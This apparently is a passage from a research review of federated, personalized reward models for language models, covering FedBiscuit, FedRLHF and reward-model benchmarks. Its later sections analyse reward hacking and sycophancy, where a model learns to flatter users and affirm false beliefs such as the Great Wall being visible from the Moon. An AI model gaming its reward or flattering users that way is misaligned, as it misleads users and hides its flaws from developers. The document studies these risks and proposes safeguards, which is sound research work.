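For each of 6,553 Reddit posts, Auto-J, an automated judge, compared a generated summary with one written by a person. Before DPO, Gemma-2B's summaries won 67.27% of the time and LLaMA-2-7B's won 76.79%. The table gives the win rates after DPO, with Gemma-2B first and LLaMA-2-7B second.

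| Base model of the selectors | One selector (FedBis) | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 86.69% / 89.63% | 78.45% / 83.29% | 73.97% / 82.04% |
| Gemma-2B | 77.34% / 86.22% | 83.81% / 91.32% | 83.12% / 89.93% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 82.56% / 91.87% | 81.90% / 90.84% | 79.31% / 90.54% |

Every version improved the summaries, by 5 to 19 percentage points. With two of the three base models, a single selector did better than three. A larger selector wasn't reliably better either. With Gemma-2B as the language model, a single Qwen2 selector with 1.5 billion weights reached 82.45%, compared with 86.69% for the smaller one.

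FedDPO, which uses no separate reward model, reached 49.03% with Gemma-2B and 77.02% with LLaMA-2-7B. Wu and colleagues write that every baseline lost at least 20%, but FedDPO's LLaMA-2-7B figure is slightly higher than before training. They suggest that FedDPO does worse because the clients' preference pairs don't resemble the language model's own outputs.

The gains in question answering were much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo compared LLaMA-2-7B's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. LLaMA-2-7B's length-corrected win rate was 4.80% before training, 5.25% after FedBis and 5.63% after FedBiscuit with three selectors. The stated uncertainties are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the gap between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

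These results show that federated selectors can improve a shared language model, but not that any client gets a personalized one. If two selectors favor elementary explanations and one favors PhD-level ones, the vote trains the shared model toward elementary explanations, and a physicist who wants PhD-level explanations receives that model too.

### Mixing rewards on the client

*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has each client run reinforcement learning locally. Each client sends the server its updates to the model that makes the decisions or writes the text, and the server averages them. Each client's reward has a general part and a part based on that client's own feedback, and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

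Their first experiment uses film ratings rather than text. Ten users from the MovieLens dataset act as clients, and a small neural network predicts whether a user will give a film at least four stars. A program simulates the feedback by adding noise to the user's real rating and then marking the prediction as too high, too low or about right. It also compares pairs of films. Averaged across five runs, accuracy rose from 62.86% to 77.71% over five rounds.

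The second figure has a problem. Fan and colleagues define the overall accuracy as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, so it can't be higher than the highest client accuracy, which they give as 75.28% in the final round.

In the second experiment, five clients each hold about 10,000 film reviews from IMDb and train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write reviews. A sentiment classifier takes the place of human feedback. The reward is

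R = λ × sentiment + (1 − λ) × fluency,

with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the five clients. Suppose one review scores 0.9 for sentiment and 0.4 for fluency, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. The client with λ = 0.1 gives them 0.45 and 0.75, so it favors the fluent one. The client with λ = 0.9 gives them 0.85 and 0.35, so it favors the enthusiastic one.

In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. After about 1,500 samples it was higher than with centralized training. But the clients trained on this same reward, so it doesn't measure whether a reader would like the reviews more. The clients' preferences also conflict much less than those of G1 and G4, because all the clients reward positive reviews and differ only in how much.

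Both methods are early and were tested on models that are now old. Later federated work has mostly taken other approaches. FedPDPO gives each client personal parts of a language model, but its tests compare the probabilities of existing responses. MoR and APPA train one language model for all clients.

The 2026 studies closest to this subject, by Kim and colleagues and by Koo and colleagues, report accuracy on held-out pairs rather than the quality of generated text. FedGD's accuracy of over 90% on synthetic clients therefore does not show how much better a client's answers would be.

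### Does pair accuracy predict better text?

A reward model's accuracy seems to be a weak guide to the quality of the language model trained with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models in a synthetic setting. They found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained language model, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

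Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested this for personal preferences. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wants from the answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the list and one that avoids it. The test had two steps:

1. Six scalar reward models ranked the pairs, which gave each model an accuracy.
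2. The same six models guided Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, either by picking the best of 16 responses or through reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged the output against each user's list.

The rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two earlier personalized benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark strongly predicts output quality, but six models are too few to support this, because the rank correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 even if accuracy and output quality were unrelated.

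Each accuracy is based on roughly 1,000 pairs, which makes it more precise, but the comparison still includes only six reward models. All six are general models that received no information about the user, so the test provides little evidence about models that clients have fine-tuned.

The link may be even weaker for reward-guided decoding, where the reward model steers the language model as it writes. This avoids generating n full responses, but the reward model has to judge incomplete text. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tests this method on three datasets and concludes that accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way to choose its reward model. A selector trained on complete responses could easily have the same problem.

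Results for best-of-n are better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares a personalized ranking model with four general reward models on nine datasets. Choosing from 64 responses, the personalized model did best on all nine, leading the best general model by 0.010 to 0.048 in ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. On four datasets, it gained little beyond 16 to 32 responses. A personalized model's ratings can therefore improve what a user receives, although word overlap is a crude measure of that improvement and this ranking model isn't federated.

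A federated study could answer much of this question with little effort. Each of the 34 annotators' reward models could pick the best of four summaries, and a separate judge, given the annotator's past choices, could compare that summary with the one the shared model picks. New choices by the annotators would be better evidence than the judge's.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a language model's outputs earn higher rewards without getting better. Even best-of-n has a mild version of this problem. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring response then has a reward about 1.03 too high when chosen from four responses, and about 1.77 too high when chosen from 16.

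Training can make this much worse, because the language model can learn to write whatever the reward model scores too highly. If a client's reward model overrates jokes, its language model may joke in an answer about a medical test. Best-of-4 can make any particular response at most four times as likely as before. Training has no such fixed limit, although a larger β helps.

FedBiscuit uses several selectors partly to prevent reward hacking, since the language model would have to exploit errors in most of them at once. But five selectors gave worse summaries than three in all six comparisons in the table above. The cause may be undertrained selectors rather than a flaw in voting. Warm-up takes 250 of the 500 rounds with five selectors, compared with 150 with three. Wu and colleagues report the best saved checkpoint of each run by default, which could hide a decline later in training. *LASeR*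 (2024) instead chooses among several reward models for each training example.

Reward hacking would be hard for a developer to notice in a federated system, because the prompts and responses stay on the device. Held-out preference pairs might not reveal it either, since the trained language model didn't write the responses in them. The device could occasionally show the user a response from the model before training and one from the model after, and restore the old model if the user stops preferring the new one's responses.

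### Flattery and falsehood

A personal reward model can cause harm even if it predicts the user's preferences perfectly, because people sometimes prefer wrong answers. Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One response agrees and praises the question, and another politely corrects the mistake. If the user picks the first, training raises its reward, and the preference data doesn't show that the response is false.

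A shared reward model offers some protection, since most other clients don't have this user's misconceptions, but personalization weakens that protection. On the synthetic data, ten local steps were enough to make a neutral model favor a client's preferred style, and a preference for agreement might be just as easy to learn. Kim and colleagues' style labels don't test for this. Ma and colleagues' benchmark wouldn't detect it well either, because even the rejected responses scored 4.55 to 4.72 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

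In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The ratings were pooled from many users, so the case is only indirect evidence about personal reward models.

Bad preferences might also spread from one topic to others. In emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies this in reward models with LoRA adapters and reports that no language model trained on the same 1,000 pairs came close to the reward model's result. Each simulated client in Kim and colleagues' work trains an adapter on 1,200 pairs, so a client who rewards bad answers on one subject may end up with a reward model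 that favors them on other subjects.

A system could limit the personal reward's influence by combining it with a general reward, as in FedRLHF, and capping the personal reward's weight, λ. Suppose the general reward model scores the correction 2 points higher than the flattering answer, and the personal one scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The correction gets the higher combined score if 2(1 − λ) > 3λ, so λ has to be below 0.4. This cap also weakens the effect of harmless preferences, such as a liking for jokes.

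Another option is to check responses for factual errors first and use the personal reward model only to choose among those that pass. The user could still get an elementary explanation with a joke, but not the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This requires a reliable fact checker, which a phone may not be able to run. It also wouldn't stop flattery that contains no false claim. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues test such limits on personalized reward models.
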